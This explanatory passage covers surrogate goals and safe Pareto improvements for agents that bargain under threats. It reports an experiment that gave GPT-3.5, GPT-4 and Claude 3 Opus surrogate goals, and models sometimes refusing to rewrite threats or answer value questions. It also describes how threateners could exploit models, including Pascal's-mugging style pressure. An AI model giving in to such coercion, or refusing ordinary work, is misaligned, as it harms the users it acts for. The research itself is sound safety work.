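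Caring much more about the sphere than about the real harm is dangerous. An agent that always yields to sphere threats will attract more of them, and with the table's figures, the principal is worse off if the agent attracts more than 2.8 times as many. The blackmailer can also raise his demand. If the agent dislikes the sphere as much as losing 300 units, it will pay 250 to stop him making it, although the principal would have lost only 100 from the real harm.

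The designer may not know how much more often the agent should yield to threats to make the sphere because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the threatener may have private information about his costs. Suppose platinum is scarce and making the sphere would cost the blackmailer 8 instead of 5. He then prefers this threat only if the agent yields to it more than about 83% of the time. If the designer makes the agent yield that often, a blackmailer with cheap platinum can exploit it more easily.

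*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives a formula for the benefit when the threatener chooses whichever threat would cost him less to carry out:

Expected gain = p × T × P(harming the surrogate costs the threatener less)

Here p is the probability that he carries out the threat and T is the harm it would do. In the example, p is 0.2 and T is 100, so the gain is 20 if he is certain to prefer the surrogate and 15 if the chance is 75%.

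Bob might also threaten to kill Alice and make the sphere, to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests making her dislike of the sphere grow without limit with its size, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger one. But this would give the stranger in Pascal's mugging another way to exploit her, because he could always describe a bigger sphere.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about spheres. Ideally, she wouldn't spend anything on preventing them except when someone threatens her, and one version of the proposal makes her care only about spheres that result from threats. But people judge what someone values partly by watching what she does. If Alice takes great care to avoid death and never does anything to prevent platinum spheres, Bob will threaten her life. She could spend money preventing spheres to convince him, but that would be wasteful. Baumann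 hopes developers can build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

The change may not last, either. Once an agent really cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can use it for blackmail. Yudkowsky raised this objection when he considered a similar idea. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may not need to change its goals, because it can adopt a policy of treating threats involving the sphere like threats to its original goals.

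### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people can agree to change their representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies or telling them to value outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome was.

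An ordinary compromise may not be safe in this sense. Two drivers playing Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but each may expect the other to swerve anyway, and so expect to lose by agreeing to the toss.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use two assumptions to get around the problem:

- Players never choose an action if another would be better for them whatever everyone else did.
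- Players behave the same way in two games with the same structure. This means that one can match up the players' actions so that each player's payoffs in one game equal their payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and then shifted by a constant.

In their example, two drivers play a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also "concede", which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second driver never concedes, because swerving is always better for him. But the drivers can use this option to build a new game with the same structure as Chicken. They first promise to act in a particular way on the choices they will write down. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together.

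| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. By the second assumption, the drivers will make the same choices as before, and in every row the new payoffs are at least as good for both.

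The drivers couldn't do this without the extra 2 units that conceding creates. In ordinary Chicken, whenever at least one driver swerves, their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 6, so any change that made neither worse off would have to leave payoffs of 5 and 1 as they were. This requires a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0, which would also leave the crash payoff at −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the drivers can often avoid this limit by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the drivers write.

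A surrogate goal works in a similar way. The agent and the blackmailer have the same choices and, by their own values, the same payoffs as before, so they should behave the same way. The principal is better off because a refusal now leads to a sphere instead of a real loss.

Even so, each side has to want to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives three reasons why it might not:

- Others who take part may demand more because they know that conflict will now do less damage.
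- Others may stay out and bargain harder against those who take part.
- The two sides may prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one.

An agent can address the danger of higher demands by promising to demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. It may also need to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. An agent could keep the promise but fail this stricter test if, for example, it demanded 60% from everyone only because it expected most of them to take part.

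*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that commit to renegotiation programs. Under demanding assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The assumptions are that the agents commit independently of each other, can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against them.

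The argument also has a gap, because a surrogate goal may be better than the agent's usual way of bargaining but not better than every alternative. In the example, it reduces the principal's loss from 28 to 8, but refusing would reduce it to 0 if the blackmailer responded to the agent's policy. The reason to prefer a surrogate goal is that the designer doesn't have to know whether the blackmailer would respond to the policy.

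### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used large language models, which learn to produce text from a huge number of examples. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning his own money.

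GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, on subjects ranging from burglary to trade wars, and people reviewed and corrected them. Each scenario came with three possible threats. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses. The surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. The third kind of threat was pointless, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

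The researchers tried four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to spend the same amount on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and then asked for a decision about the rewritten text.
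- A variant of the three-step procedure used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps of the procedure take place in separate conversations, so when the model decides, it sees only what looks like a real threat. If it knew that the threatener would merely burn money, it might be less willing to give in. If the model detects and rewrites the threat perfectly, this method guarantees that it gives in equally often to both kinds of threat.

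The researchers used 69 scenarios for fine-tuning and the other 32 for testing. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was the more capable model. Training it on decisions without reasoning worked poorly.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. If a model originally gave in to the rumour threat 8 times out of 20, it should also give in to the money-burning threat about 8 times out of 20. They squared the difference between the two probabilities and averaged it over the scenarios. Chance inflates this figure. Two sets of 20 fair coin tosses have an average squared difference of 0.025 in the share of heads, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so a very good match can produce a slightly negative score.

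Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step procedure just behind it and the single prompt far worse. GPT-3.5 was the exception on the three-step procedure, where it refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Side effects and limits

A surrogate goal shouldn't change how an agent behaves when nobody is threatening it. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without any threat, for instance in an accident or a work of art. They compared how often each model chose to save the money before and after getting the surrogate goal.

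| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Closest | 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Almost as close | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Single prompt, without reasoning | Much worse | More than 10 points |

The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. Neither that procedure nor fine-tuning noticeably changed how models responded to real threats, and both largely avoided making models give in more often to pointless ones. The single prompt did badly on real threats and had mixed effects on pointless ones.

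The models also took standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on the scores. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer. GPT-4's scores didn't drop with the same prompt, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

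These models were at least two years old when the paper appeared. Later models may follow a single prompt better or refuse less often to rewrite threats, so the gaps between the methods may not last. The reason for separating the three steps doesn't depend on the model, although mistakes in detecting or rewriting threats can still spoil the result.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple. The model could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart. A business might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. A real threat may also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

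The experiment also left out the threatener's choice of what to threaten. It shows that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, but not that anyone would threaten to burn money as a result. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat.

### How models respond to threats without a surrogate goal

In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others gave in too readily. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to a threat to do something harmless, such as bake pizzas, as to a real threat. A model that pays someone not to bake pizzas isn't weighing the threatened harm against the cost of paying.

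The researchers suspect that the text used to train the models contains very few threats that are really pointless. If someone in a story demands 100 dollars and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves, the person threatened probably has a reason to care about the bread. A model that has learned from such stories may reasonably predict that the target will pay. This makes it less likely that systems trained on human examples will learn to dismiss strange threats as people do.

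The main experiment can't show how often models refuse to give in to effective threats or give in to silly ones, because the researchers changed the prompt to reduce both tendencies. They told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly or unbelievable ones, and gave examples of each, so the rates at which the models gave in partly reflect those instructions.

The models also only gave advice. The prompt described a situation, asked what the person in it should do and offered two answers. No model controlled a bank account or negotiated with anyone. A model that advises a restaurant owner to refuse might still pay when managing the restaurant's money itself, especially if the threat arrives in the middle of a long task.

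A model's answers about its own values are even weaker evidence of what it would do. The statements about values and personality included 17 about acausal cooperation, which means cooperating with agents whose choices one can't causally affect. The researchers used the statements to check whether a surrogate goal changed the models' answers. They didn't test whether a model's stated willingness to cooperate in this way matched its behavior.

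The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models' reasoning and behaviour separately. Some tests will check whether models understand safe Pareto improvements, and others whether they recommend or make commitments that would rule such improvements out. It wants to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between models that instruct other models. So far, it has reported only informal experience, which suggests that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material. Oesterheld and other researchers released a dataset on decision-theoretic reasoning in 2025, but a good score on such problems wouldn't show that a model would refuse a blackmailer.

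None of these results shows how a model responds to a very improbable penalty. The pointless threats in the experiment would have been harmless even if someone had carried them out, while the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* threatens something terrible that will almost certainly never happen. To test whether a model gives in to that kind of threat, researchers could give it a budget and a task, have a stranger threaten it, and keep increasing the number of victims. If the model refused at first but paid once the number was large enough, with no new evidence that the threat was real, the stranger would have found a way to control it.
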